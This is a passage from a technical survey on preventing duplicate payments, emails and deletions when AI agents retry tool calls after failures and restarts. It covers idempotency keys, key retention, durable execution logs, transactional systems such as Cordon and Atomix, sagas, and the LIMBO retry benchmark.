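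The colleague's change is lost even though setting a status is idempotent. *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) uses the same sequence of events to show that idempotent operations are not enough when several programs share data. Deleting the draft invoice by its path could also erase a colleague's work if the colleague has reused the path for another file. This can happen even without a retry, because the agent's original request may take effect late. Deleting by a permanent identifier avoids the problem, as long as the storage service never reuses identifiers.

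### Conditional writes

Where a service has no permanent identifiers, the agent can attach a condition to its request. The service then makes the change only if the data is still as the agent last saw it. The condition usually refers to a version number or to an ETag, a label that changes whenever the content does. For the draft file, this works as follows:

1. The agent looks at the file and sees that it is version 7.
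2. It sends "delete this file if it is still version 7". The service deletes the file, but the network loses the reply.
3. A colleague saves a new file at the same path, which the service labels version 8.
4. The agent sends its request again. The version doesn't match, so the service deletes nothing.

Checking a record's version number is safer than checking its content. Suppose the agent sends "mark the invoice as paid if it is unpaid", and the bank later returns the money, so a colleague marks the invoice as unpaid again. A delayed copy of the agent's request would meet that condition and mark the invoice as paid. A check on the version number would reject the copy, because the number never returns to an old value.

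If a conditional write is refused after a lost reply, the agent may still not be able to tell whether its own first request worked or somebody else changed the file first. Conditional writes also need an earlier version to check against, which a new payment or email doesn't have. In *Your Idempotency Check Has a Race in It*, Dominte therefore recommends them more for updating existing records than for detecting repeated messages.

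### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key gives a payment an identity before the payment exists. The client, in this case the harness, chooses the key:

1. When the model asks to pay the invoice, the harness creates a key, such as PAY-118. It saves the key and the complete request where neither a crash nor a checkpoint restore can erase them.
2. It sends the request with the key attached.
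3. If no reply arrives, it sends the same request with the same key. After a restart, it reads the saved copy and does the same.
4. When the acknowledgement arrives, the harness saves it and adds it to the context.

The service has its own part of the procedure:

1. It tries to add the key to a table in which each key can appear only once.
2. If the key is new, it makes the charge and stores the reply alongside the key.
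3. If the key is already there with a reply, it returns that reply and charges nothing.
4. If the key is there without a reply, the first request is still running, so the service tells the sender to wait.

The table follows the $500 payment through three failures. All copies of the request carry the key PAY-118.

| Failure | First copy to arrive | Second copy to arrive | The supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
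| Lost reply | The service makes the charge, but the network loses the reply | The service returns the stored reply | $500 |
| Late commit | The retry overtakes the original, and the service makes the charge | The service finds the key in its table and charges nothing | $500 |
| Redelivery | The service makes the charge | The service finds the key in its table and charges nothing | $500 |

The harness has to attach the key to the first request. If it adds one only after a timeout, an original request that arrives late has no key and causes a second charge. In a redelivery, the harness receives no error that would prompt it to add a key.

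### Why resending is enough

Li proved that an agent that can only check for a charge cannot avoid both duplicates and losses when requests may take effect late. Li's second proposition shows that keys remove this limit if the service meets three conditions:

- It executes each key at most once.
- It returns the original outcome when a key arrives again.
- If a batch of actions stops partway, sending the same key again resumes it at the point where it stopped.

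The agent makes the action take effect exactly once by resending the request with the same idempotency key until it receives an acknowledgement. This works whether the first request never ran, ran without a reply, is still on its way, ran partially or reached the service twice. At most one execution has an effect because every copy carries the same key, and at least one does because the agent keeps resending until the service acknowledges the request.

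The third condition matters when one request pays several suppliers. If the service pays the first of three and then fails, a repeat of the request has to pay only the other two. Restarting the whole batch would pay the first supplier twice, and treating the batch as finished would leave two unpaid.

Li's proof also requires the service to store the key for as long as a copy might arrive, and to acknowledge the request eventually. Real services don't always send that acknowledgement. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the older v1 interface saves the first reply to a key once execution has begun, even if that reply is a general server error, and returns it to every repeat. An agent that keeps resending the request will not cause a second charge, but it may never get an acknowledgement, in which case it has to look up the charge. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer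 v2 interface retries failed or partially failed work when the same key arrives, which is closer to what the proof requires.

### What the service has to remember

Lee and colleagues built RIFL, a general implementation of the service's side of idempotency, for a storage system that spreads its data over many servers. They divided the work into four problems.

RIFL first identifies each request by the client's unique number and a sequence number that the client assigns to the request. Both numbers stay the same in every attempt.

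The server also needs a lasting record that the request is complete, including the reply. It writes this record and the change itself in a single step, so that neither can exist without the other. This avoids the ordering problem that the harness has with its log. A payment service can do the same when the balance and the list of keys are in the same database. If it has to ask an outside bank to move the money, it becomes a client that can't be sure whether its request went through, and needs to send the bank a key of its own.

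The server that receives a retry needs the record of the first attempt. After a crash, a large service may move data to another server, which would treat a retry as a new request if the record hadn't moved too. RIFL stores the record with the data that the request changed and moves the two together. If a request changes several items, RIFL uses a fixed rule to choose which item to store the record with, so that a retry goes to the server that has the record.

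The last problem is deleting old records. A server can delete a record once the client has the reply, because the client will not retry after that. Each RIFL client therefore includes in every request the lowest request number still awaiting a reply, and the server deletes that client's records for lower numbers. A crashed client can't send this information, so RIFL also requires clients to renew a lease regularly. When a lease runs out, the server deletes the client's records and refuses any later request made under that lease.

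Lee and colleagues considered deleting each record after a set time, but decided against it because a client disconnected for longer than that could retry and cause a second execution without anyone noticing. With a lease, the client at least gets an error, though it may still be unable to determine whether its request went through.

RIFL added only 530 nanoseconds, or about 4%, to a write that already took 13.5 microseconds. A bank transfer takes far longer, so the time needed to check a key is probably not a reason for a payment service to refuse one.

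RIFL guarantees exactly-once execution only if the client doesn't crash and lose its state. Lee and colleagues accept this limit, but an agent may restart often. If a restarted agent counts as a new client, when it retries a payment, the retry has a new identifier, so RIFL executes it even if the first attempt succeeded.

### How long a key must last

Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski (1990), in *Efficient At-Most-Once Messages Based on Synchronized Clocks*, worked out how long a receiver needs to remember a message. In their protocol the sender puts a timestamp on each message, and the receiver keeps its records for a period ρ. If the sender may send the message again up to *N* times, this period has to satisfy:

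ρ > ε + δ + RT(*N*)

Here ε is the largest likely difference between the two clocks, δ is the time within which the network delivers a message with high probability, and RT(*N*) is the time between the first attempt and the last one. The record has to last long enough for the final copy to arrive.

Clocks at the time typically differed by less than a tenth of a second, and the internet's designers allowed two minutes for δ. Liskov and colleagues chose five minutes for ρ. For an agent, the last term can be much larger than the others. If the harness crashes at 5 p.m. on Friday, just after sending the payment, and someone restarts it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the retry comes 64 hours after the first attempt. The service therefore has to keep the key for slightly longer than that.

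Many services don't keep keys for that long. Stripe's v1 interface may delete them after 24 hours, and Lead Bank's expire after 48. Stripe's v2 interface recognises a repeat for 30 days, so it is the only one of the three that would catch the payment on Monday. Dominte suggests that a day is enough for repeats caused by the network or a queue, and that a week also covers manual retries after a long weekend.

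How the service handles a request whose key it has deleted matters just as much. Under Liskov and colleagues' protocol, the receiver rejects any message older than its records as a possible duplicate, so it sometimes rejects a new message but never accepts a repeat. Stripe's v1 interface instead treats a deleted key as new, so the agent's retry on Monday could pay the supplier another $500.

For this reason, the harness should also save the time of its first attempt. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying, with either the old key or a new one, if they still don't know the outcome after 24 hours. They should then look up the payment, and contact Stripe support if that doesn't show what happened.

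The draft standard allows a service to require keys that contain a time, so it can delete them when they expire. A service could also use that time to reject a request with an expired key instead of executing it.

### When the key or the request changes

A key protects a payment only if it stays the same between attempts. In part of Li's experiments, every simulated service accepted keys and some timed-out requests took effect late. Agents retried with the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. The restored agents in Zheng and colleagues' bank test also produced duplicates when they generated new reference numbers.

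Some developers calculate the key from the text of the request, so that identical requests get identical keys. arpitbhayani.me's *Designing Idempotent API Endpoints for Payments* points out that an extra space or a different order of fields changes the key. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) adds that language models often make such changes when they regenerate a call after a timeout.

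Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) similarly puts the key in the ordinary program code between the model and the service, because every call passes through that code and it behaves the same way each time.

The opposite mistake is to send the old key with different details. A service that checked only the key would return the reply to the first request. An agent that reused one invoice's key for another would therefore treat both as paid when it had paid only the first. Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015) introduced an error for this case, and the draft standard also recommends one (code 422).

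That check can block a legitimate retry. Suppose the agent sends the supplier a confirmation email, loses the email service's reply and restarts from a checkpoint. The model writes the email again in slightly different words, and the service rejects it because the text differs from the first request with that key. The agent may then retry with a new key, and the supplier gets two emails. The harness can avoid this by saving the first version and resending it. The draft standard also lets a service compare only selected parts of a request, so a payment service could check the amount and the recipient and ignore the description.

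Sometimes a payment's details have to change, for example because the account number was wrong. Stripe advises using a new key for the corrected payment, but only after confirming that the original payment failed and is not still running.

### Two copies at the same moment

A service can follow a sensible procedure and still charge twice if it first looks up the key and then saves it as a separate step. Dominte describes how this happens:

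1. Two copies of a payment request arrive half a millisecond apart.
2. The service looks up the key for the first copy and finds nothing.
3. It looks up the key for the second copy and also finds nothing.
4. It makes the charge for both.

Repeated attempts overlap more often than one might expect, because they tend to come in bursts. A queue may hand a task to a second worker while the first is still working on it, or many clients may retry at once when a service recovers from a failure. Tests that send one request at a time will not reveal the problems this overlap causes.

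The remedy is to check for the key and claim it in a single database operation. If both copies try to add the same key to a table that allows it only once, one succeeds and the other fails. Putting the lookup and the insertion in one transaction is not enough, because under a common database setting both transactions can still find the key missing.

If a second copy of a request arrives while the first is still running, the draft standard recommends that the service return a conflict error (code 409). Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* describes a billing service that also returns the number of seconds to wait. The agent should wait and retry with the same key. If it treats the conflict as a failure and retries with a new key, it can start a second payment.

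Dominte thinks that if a sender repeats a request after the first one has finished, the reply should not reveal that it was a repeat. Stripe instead labels replayed replies. The label seems useful for an agent because it shows the harness that an earlier attempt went through.

### Retries at more than one layer

Several layers of software may each retry an action on their own. In slides for a developer summit on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, Munjal counts five such layers and says that each depends on another's precautions. An idempotency key covers only retries made below the layer that created it.

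In the earlier example, retries by both the client library and the harness turned one tool call into nine requests. If the library creates a new key whenever the harness calls it, those nine requests carry three different keys, and the supplier could get $1,500. If the harness creates the key and passes it to the library, all nine carry the same key and the supplier gets $500.

Stripe's client libraries can create idempotency keys automatically for their own retries. If a program retries across separate library calls or restarts, Stripe tells developers to create and save a key themselves. The v2 interface generates a key for any request that arrives without one, but this would not link two separate requests for the same payment.

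The highest layer that might retry should therefore create the key. For an agent, this may be the queue that starts it. If the queue hands the same invoice to two workers and each harness creates a random key, the service treats the requests as two unrelated payments. Lee and colleagues suggest adding identifiers at every layer, beginning with the user's browser. They note that the final client is a person, who may click again after a crash, and conclude that people must be able to check whether an action took effect.

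### Deriving the key from the invoice

A random key works if the harness saves it before the first attempt and every later attempt can find it. If several workers or restarted agents might handle the same invoice, calculating the key from something they all have is safer. Stripe gives the example of using a shopping cart's ID to prevent a customer from submitting an order twice. The table compares ways of forming a key for the invoice.

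| How the key is formed | A restarted agent pays the same invoice again | The supplier sends another invoice for $500 |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a random key for each call | The key is new, so the supplier gets $1,000 | The agent pays it correctly |
| From the text of the request | The key matches only if the model repeats the text exactly | The service may treat it as a repeat, so it stays unpaid |
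| From the supplier and the amount | The key matches, so the supplier gets $500 | The service treats it as a repeat, so it stays unpaid |
| From the workflow run and the step | The key matches if the agent continues the same run | The key is new, so the agent pays it correctly |
| From the supplier, the invoice number and the action | The key matches, so the supplier gets $500 | The key is new, so the agent pays it correctly |

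Keys based on the workflow step work for a program that always performs the same steps in the same order. But an agent may act differently after a restart, so step 3 could be a payment the first time and an email the second. These keys also fail to prevent a duplicate if the queue delivers the invoice twice, because each delivery starts a separate run with different keys.

An invoice number avoids both problems, but the key has to change when a payment is repeated deliberately. If the bank returns the $500 because the supplier's account is closed, the company has to pay the same invoice again, but the service would respond to the old key by returning the old acknowledgement instead of paying. The harness can add a counter to the key, so that PAY-118-1 becomes PAY-118-2. It should raise the counter only when a person or the payment service has confirmed that the first payment is no longer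 in effect, not merely because a request timed out.

The key should name the action because payments are not the only side effect. The confirmation email needs its own key, such as EMAIL-118-1, and its own saved text.

Invoice numbers are easy to guess, and Jena and colleagues warn that someone who guesses a key could retrieve the stored reply to another customer's request. They recommend random keys, and advise services to combine each key with information about the client that sent it. If the harness scrambles the invoice number with a secret value, the key looks random but is always the same for the same invoice. This also keeps the supplier's details out of the key, which follows Stripe's advice not to put sensitive data in keys.

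### Which standards require a key?

The draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is still a working document and reached its eighth numbered revision on 22 October 2026. It recommends that clients *should* send a key with each request where they need idempotency, but it doesn't require every service to accept keys. A service may make keys compulsory for an operation, and should then reject requests without one. The firm requirements are that a client must not use the same key for two different requests, and that a service must publish its rules for keys, including when they expire.

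Under the draft's current wording, which the working group is still discussing, a repeated request should receive a reply "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent". That wording doesn't specify whether a service should return an earlier error again, as Stripe's v1 interface does, or retry the work, as v2 does.

Companies also accept keys in different ways. The draft lists Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay as using a header named Idempotency-Key, while PayPal has its own header and Square puts the key in the request body. Jena and colleagues caution that a client can't assume an unfamiliar service will respect a key. A service that ignores the key may return an ordinary success message, so the harness needs to know each service's rules in advance.

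The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers give a tool a hint that marks it as idempotent, meaning that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect. An agent's software can take this as a sign that a failed call is safe to retry (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The default is "not idempotent", so a tool without the hint counts as unsafe to repeat.

Nothing enforces the hint, and the post warns that it may be wrong and that software should not trust hints from unknown providers. Even when the hint is correct, a retry can do harm. A tool that deletes whatever file is at a given path fits the definition, but a second call can delete a new draft that a colleague has saved there since the first. The hint also covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't apply to a retry in which the model has reworded the request.

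In the version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released on 28 July 2026, the core no longer keeps a session between the agent's software and the tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A retry may therefore reach a different copy of the tool's server, so all copies need access to the same table of keys. The number that identifies each MCP request can't serve as a key, because when a server needs more information before it runs a tool, the client sends the call again with the answers, and the specification requires a different number on the second request.

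Li recommends that protocols such as MCP add a standard argument for idempotency keys to every tool that is not safe to repeat. Until they do, a developer who offers a payment tool can add such an argument and pass its value to the payment service. The harness should supply the key, since a model that writes its own may write a different one when it retries.

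## How can a restarted agent find out what it already did?

An idempotency key prevents a retry from making a second payment, but a restarted harness still has to recover which key it used and which step it had reached. If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent also has to find out whether its first attempt worked. Programs that transferred money or printed tickets had this problem long before AI agents did, and many remedies for agents are adapted from the ones used in those programs.

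### Asking the service where the agent stopped

*Implementing Recoverable Requests Using Queues* (Bernstein, Hsu and Mann, 1990) describes a client program that recovers from a crash by asking the system what the client last did. The client gives each request an identifier and sends one request at a time. A queue in durable storage holds the request until a server is ready, and another queue holds the reply. The server takes the request, makes the changes and stores the reply in a single transaction. If the server crashes partway, the database undoes the changes and the request goes back into the queue.

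When the client reconnects, the system gives it three things:

- the identifier of the last request it received from the client
- the identifier of the request whose reply the client last collected
- a short note that the client saved when it collected that reply

Suppose a payment service's harness has finished with payment PAY-117 and crashes at some point during PAY-118. The two identifiers show where it stopped.

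| Last request received | Last reply collected | What happened | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAY-117 | PAY-117 | PAY-118 never arrived | Sends PAY-118 |
| PAY-118 | PAY-117 | The service has the request, but the harness has no reply | Waits for the reply without sending again |
| PAY-118 | PAY-118 | The harness collected the reply before the crash | Fetches the reply again if it had not acted on it |

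The client program in the paper follows the same logic:

1. It connects and receives the two identifiers and the note.
2. If the identifiers differ, it collects the outstanding reply and processes it.
3. If they match but it had not processed the reply, it fetches the reply again. The system keeps a copy for this purpose.
4. It then sends its remaining requests, waiting for each reply before sending the next request.

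A request that never arrived needs no extra step, because the client sends it in step 4. The client must still know what the request was, so in a later version of the method, described in *Queued Transaction Processing* (Bernstein, 2012), it saves each request before sending it.

The system can store so little because the client never has two requests open at once. An agent that makes several tool calls in parallel would need a separate pair of identifiers for each call. In the first row of the table, if a delayed copy of PAY-118 can still arrive after the harness reconnects, sending the request again is safe only if the service accepts each identifier no more than once.

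Bernstein and colleagues point out that the person using the client can also have a "memory lapse". They suggest that users write down the identifier of their last request, for example on paper.

### Reading the state of a device

The server's transaction protects changes in the database, but not any action the client has to take outside the database, such as printing a ticket. If the client crashes while printing, it can fetch the server's reply again, but the reply doesn't show whether the ticket came out.

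The client can find out if the printer is testable, meaning that a program can read its state. Suppose the printer can report the number of the next blank ticket:

1. Before collecting the reply, the client reads the number, 5001, and saves it in its note.
2. It collects the reply and starts to print the ticket.
3. It crashes, restarts and gets the note back when it reconnects.
4. It reads the printer again. If the number is now 5002, the ticket has already come out. If it is still 5001, the client prints the ticket.

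This test works because only one client uses the printer and the ticket comes out immediately. The company's bank balance would be a poor test of whether the agent paid an invoice, since other payments change it too. A charge listed under PAY-118 would be much better evidence, but a missing charge proves little while the first request may still be on its way.

In the 2012 lecture, Bernstein advises undoing an action that a crash may have interrupted, if possible, or repeating it if that is harmless. If neither is possible, he says, "it had better be testable". To make it testable, the client permanently records the device's state just before acting. After a restart, if the recorded state differs from the current one, the client asks an operator whether to abandon the action. If the surrounding transaction fails, the rollback must not erase this record.

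When a client has nothing it can read to find out whether it acted, Bernstein and colleagues advise it to assume that it did not, and to act again if a repeat does no harm. For instance, a screen can show the same reply twice if the reply includes the request's identifier, so that the user can ignore the second copy. If a repeat would do harm, they suggest asking someone to find out what happened, or accepting that some replies will get lost.

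The lecture recommends labelling a receipt with the request's serial number so that the client can safely send the receipt twice. An agent could do this by putting "Payment PAY-118" in the subject line of its confirmation email. The supplier might still get two emails, but would be less likely to expect two payments.

### Logging every step and replaying the log

An agent can also rely on its own records. In durable execution, the software that runs a program saves the result of each step in a durable log and uses it to restore the program's progress after a crash. For an agent, the steps are its calls to the model and to its tools. Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) show in *Durable AI Loops* how to add durable execution to existing agent frameworks with Restate, their company's product. The developer wraps the model and each tool in a function that records the results.

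A restart then works as follows:

1. A new process runs the agent's program from the beginning.
2. When the program reaches a call that has a result in the log, it receives that result and makes no new call.
3. When it reaches a call with no logged result, it makes the call and logs what comes back.

The table shows what happens if the agent crashes at different points in the invoice task and the services don't recognise repeated requests.

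| When the crash comes | Last entry in the log | What the restarted agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the model is choosing the first step | The user's request | Calls the model again | No side effect yet |
| After logging the payment call, before sending it | "Pay $500" | Sends the payment | The supplier gets $500 |
| After the charge, before logging the reply | "Pay $500" | Sends the payment again | The supplier gets $1,000 |
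| After logging the reply | "Payment acknowledged" | Asks the model for the next step | The supplier gets $500 |
| After logging the email's text, before sending it | The email's text | Sends the email | One email |
| After the email goes out, before logging this | The email's text | Sends the email again | Two emails |
| After deleting the draft, before logging this | "Delete the draft" | Tries to delete it again and finds no file | No harm, unless a new file has the same name |

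The restarted agent behaves correctly unless the crash came between an action's effect and its log entry. Adding more log entries can't solve this ordering problem. But if the agent makes one call at a time, a crash can leave only one action in doubt, and the harness can look up whether it happened, ask a person, or retry it safely with an idempotency key.

### Why a checkpoint is weaker

If the harness saved a checkpoint only at the start of the task, the agent would pay and email the supplier again after a crash during the deletion. With a log entry for every call, the agent would repeat at most the deletion.

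Saving a checkpoint after every call would protect the agent about as well as a log, as long as the software finishes each save before the agent goes on. LangChain's *Durable execution*, part of the LangGraph documentation, offers developers three settings:

- With "exit", LangGraph saves only when the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person. A crash in the middle loses all progress since the run began.
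- With "async", it saves while the next step is already running. If the program crashes at that point, the save may never finish.
- With "sync", it finishes saving before the next step starts.

An agent on the "async" setting could pay the invoice, start on the email, crash, and restart with no record of the payment. For payments, the extra time that "sync" takes is probably worth it.

A book chapter from Manning compares logging each step's output with saving a program's exact state. Logging requires little support from the underlying software, but the log can grow large and the program must be deterministic, meaning it takes the same path each time it receives the same results. Saving the exact state avoids both problems but works only if the software can convert that state into a storable form.

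### Why the log needs the model's output

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the harness has to log the model's output and reuse it during replay. Suppose the harness logged only the tools' results and called the model again. In the first run, the model started by paying the invoice, so the log starts with the payment's acknowledgement. In the replay, the model might start by looking up the supplier's bank details. Depending on how the software matches calls to log entries, it could return the acknowledgement as the bank details, or detect the mismatch and stop.

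Even if the model repeated the payment, it might write a new reference number, as the restored agents did in Zheng and colleagues' bank test. Replaying the original output preserves the reference number, the amount and the wording of the email. The harness must save this output before carrying out the tool call.

Temporal, a widely used system for durable execution, has a *LangGraph integration* that requires developers to choose how each step of a LangGraph agent runs. A step can run as an "Activity", which Temporal retries if it fails, or inside the main program, where it must be deterministic. Model calls aren't deterministic, so they belong in Activities.

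Parallel tool calls can also make a replay differ from the original run. Ewen and colleagues say that, for this reason, Restate does not support them without extra work. They advise developers to put the parallel calls inside a single tool and coordinate them with Restate's own functions.

### What durable execution leaves to the tool's author

According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, a completed Activity does not run again during a replay. But Temporal records an Activity only after it returns a result or an error. If the machine running it charges a customer and crashes before reporting the result, Temporal runs the Activity again. Temporal guarantees that the agent's main program will observe the Activity as "completed exactly once", but warns that the Activity itself may run several times.

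Temporal's page on *idempotent distributed transactions* says that "no activity runs more than once to completion". That can't be right if, as the company's main documentation describes, a payment can succeed, go unreported and run again.

Temporal relies on developers to make Activities safe to repeat, and recommends an idempotency key built from the run and Activity identifiers. It also recommends keeping Activities small, so that a retry after a failure repeats less work.

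Temporal can't detect that a machine has crashed, so it waits for a time limit and then treats the Activity as stopped. If the payment is just slow, the first attempt may still be running when Temporal starts the second. A reply in the forum thread *Execution Guarantees of Activities* suggests that an Activity that isn't safe to repeat could report its progress while it runs. A later attempt can then read the last report and avoid calling the payment service again. Like the note in the 1990 design, this fails if a crash comes between the charge and the report.

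AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in *Idempotency and retries* that developers can choose whether to risk repeating a step or leaving it undone. By default, its software starts a step without waiting to confirm that it has logged the start, and runs the step again after an interruption. With the at-most-once setting, it waits for that confirmation before starting the step. If a crash then interrupts the step, the software reports an error on restart instead of running the step again. AWS recommends this setting for charging a card or sending a one-off text message.

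The at-most-once setting applies to each attempt, so developers must also turn off retries. AWS overstates the guarantee when it says that this combination makes a step run "exactly once end-to-end". If the crash comes after the software logs the start and before it sends the payment, the payment never happens. The harness can at least use the error to identify which payment to check.

AWS also warns developers to generate idempotency keys inside a logged step, because a random key generated outside one changes on replay.

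LangChain advises developers to put each side effect in its own task. When it resumes, LangGraph should then retrieve the results of finished tasks and rerun only the unfinished ones. Developers still have to use idempotency keys or check for existing results, because a task may have taken effect before it failed. The advice also depends on LangGraph working as documented, and in Khan's tests one version repeated a finished step whose result it had already saved.

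Ewen and colleagues make the strongest promise, that Restate gives developers "idempotency for free" and spares them from building their own keys and replay logic. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is plausible when one agent calls another through Restate, because the software then manages both ends. An outside payment service keeps its own records, so Restate's log cannot stop it from charging twice if a crash comes after the charge but before the log entry.

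### Holding actions back until the task is ready

Durable execution carries out each action as soon as the model asks for it. Several research systems delay actions so that a crash or a change of plan is less likely to leave work half done. They use transactions, an idea from databases, in which the system collects changes and then either makes them final together (a commit) or abandons them (an abort). *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea mainly to data analysis, while Cordon and Atomix deal more directly with emails and other outside effects.

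Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, place their system between the agent and its tools. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. When the agent asks to delete the draft, Cordon marks the file as deleted in a separate view of the folder. The agent sees the change, but the real file stays where it is.
2. When the agent asks to pay and to send the email, Cordon puts both requests in an outbox, each with an idempotency key.
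3. At the end, Cordon checks the whole set of changes against the user's request and the company's rules.
4. If the set passes, Cordon saves a list of the changes, deletes the real file and releases the payment and the email. If not, it discards everything.

If the agent crashes before step 4, no money has moved, so the company can safely restart the task. A crash during step 4 brings back the original problem, because Cordon could release the payment and stop before recording it. After a restart, Cordon does not resend an outside action it may already have sent unless there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. It records the case for a person to examine or for later correction. It also flags the task for manual review if commands had started running and it can't determine how far they got.

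In 15 trials with failed file operations, Cordon restored the files completely and the task could continue every time. A standard restore with Git, a version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. The paper's largest test covered 45 workflows with risks such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm, whereas defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14. Neither test counted duplicate payments or emails, so the results are stronger evidence that Cordon can hold back and undo local changes than that it can handle a lost reply.

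### What Atomix does with different kinds of action

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether the agent can reverse them. It lets a cancellable hotel booking go through at once and cancels it if the task fails. It holds back an irreversible action, such as an email, until commit, and meanwhile the agent gets a reply that the email is queued.

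Holding back a payment is a problem when the agent needs the result for its next step, as it often does. While the payment is queued, the agent has no payment reference to include in its email. If the payment service accepts idempotency keys, Atomix can let the payment go ahead immediately and hold back only the email.

The researchers tested this with 500 tasks that failed or changed course before an email should have gone out. The table shows how many emails each method sent anyway. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that succeeded.

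| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Carry out each action, then compensate | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

Two older methods did as well as Atomix once the researchers had adapted them to email. Atomix was more convenient because it needed about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 to 50 for the older methods. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer labelling each tool correctly.

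Atomix was less clearly better at completing tasks. On a customer-service benchmark where 30% of tool calls failed, agents using Atomix finished 57% of 30 tasks without leftover errors. Agents that restored a checkpoint and ran again finished 53%, which is no real difference, and agents using other methods finished 0–7%. In a simulation where 30% of calls arrived twice, Atomix succeeded in every run, while the alternatives succeeded in 12–18%. But when duplicate deliveries were the only fault added to the customer-service benchmark, at a rate of 10%, agents with no protection did about as well as those using Atomix.

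Mohammadi and colleagues also crashed a small version of Atomix at four points around an effect, 50 times at each point. It never duplicated the effect, but it lost the effect in all 100 runs where the crash came before it, including the 50 where the system had already logged the intended action. This is at-most-once behavior, and the researchers do not claim that Atomix guarantees exactly-once effects across crashes.

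If a task includes two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release one before the other. For example, a payment could go through and an email could then fail on every retry. Atomix then stops and records which action succeeded, but only cooperation between the two outside services could make both actions succeed or fail together.

### Why a refund does not erase a duplicate

Once an action has taken effect, the agent can only compensate for it by taking another action that counteracts it. A saga is a series of steps that each have a matching compensation. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the earlier steps, usually in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to groups of agents.

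For the invoice, a refund request would compensate for the payment and a correction for the email, and a backup copy would replace the deleted draft. Sagas are most useful when the company wants to abandon the whole task. If the deletion fails after the payment and the email have succeeded, retrying the deletion makes more sense than asking the supplier for the money back.

A refund doesn't fully undo a duplicate payment. The company is short $500 until the supplier returns it, which may take a while, and someone may have to explain the extra entries in both companies' accounts. Apologizing for a duplicate email also means sending the supplier a third message.

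A refund carries the same risks as the payment. If the agent requests a refund, gets no reply and requests it again, it may reverse both payments and leave the supplier with nothing. The supplier also ends up with nothing if the agent wrongly assumes that it paid twice and reverses the only payment. The agent should therefore confirm that two charges exist before requesting a refund, and the refund needs its own idempotency key.

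Compensation can also fail without anyone noticing. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensations fail in a simulation of 600 tasks. When they turned off Atomix's tracking of these failures, the system reported all 600 tasks as clean, although 36 still had uncorrected effects. With tracking on, it reported every task correctly.

Reversing one step can also make a later one wrong. If the agent has emailed the supplier to confirm the payment and then reverses that payment, the email becomes false. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes meeting times and sends invitations, then discovers that it used an outdated calendar. It can go back to before it proposed the times, but the invitations have already been sent and may be for a time that is no longer possible.

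Their system, DART, checks for such dependencies before it restores a single step. It refuses if a later step has already used the result or if the restore would cross an effect that the developer has marked as irreversible. In an audit of 47 attempted recoveries, it allowed 35 and refused 12, and the researchers judged all 47 decisions correct. People had defined the permitted restore points in advance. The researchers also introduced only failures that the software could detect, so the audit does not cover an agent that pays twice without seeing an error.

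When DART refuses, it reruns the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as safe but wasteful. If the task has outside effects, rerunning it is safe only if every action is safe to repeat. Otherwise the new run would pay the invoice a second time.

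## Does preventing duplicates depend on the model, the harness or the service?

A model can prevent a duplicate payment by looking for the first one before it retries. A harness can prevent one by delaying the retry or attaching an idempotency key, and a service can prevent one by ignoring repeats. Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure how much each matters. The number of duplicates depended mostly on the model when checking immediately would show what had happened to a request, and mostly on whether the service accepted idempotency keys when it would not.

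### How LIMBO tests an agent

LIMBO simulates six services that an office agent might use: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li uses the word "contract" for a service's rules on repeated requests and read-backs. The table shows some of these rules.

| Action | Safe to repeat? | How the agent can check whether it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a customer | Only with an idempotency key | A list of charges that is always current |
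| Refund a charge | Yes | The same list |
| Send an email | No | A Sent folder that can be two minutes out of date |
| Post to Weibo | No | A list of posts that can be three minutes out of date |
| Post to X | No | None |
| Start a deployment | No | A list of deployments that is always current |

Eleven kinds of action are not naturally idempotent, and only two of them accept a key.

Li wrote twelve kinds of task. In one, which resembles the invoice example, the agent has to charge two or three customers and then email the finance team. Every instruction ends with a request to perform each action exactly once.

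In most runs, LIMBO attaches one fault to one action. Li used twelve kinds of fault:

- Four produce a timeout. The request may never execute, execute but lose its reply, execute 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or execute after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.
- Two produce a general server error, one with and one without the action having taken effect.
- One stops a batch of changes halfway.
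- One delivers a request twice while the agent sees an ordinary success message.
- Four are clear refusals, such as a message that the agent is sending too many requests.

Time in LIMBO is simulated, so an agent can wait an hour without holding up the experiment. It can also ask a simulated human operator, who looks up what happened to each failed request and answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent files a report that includes a status and a list of any operations whose outcome it is unsure of.

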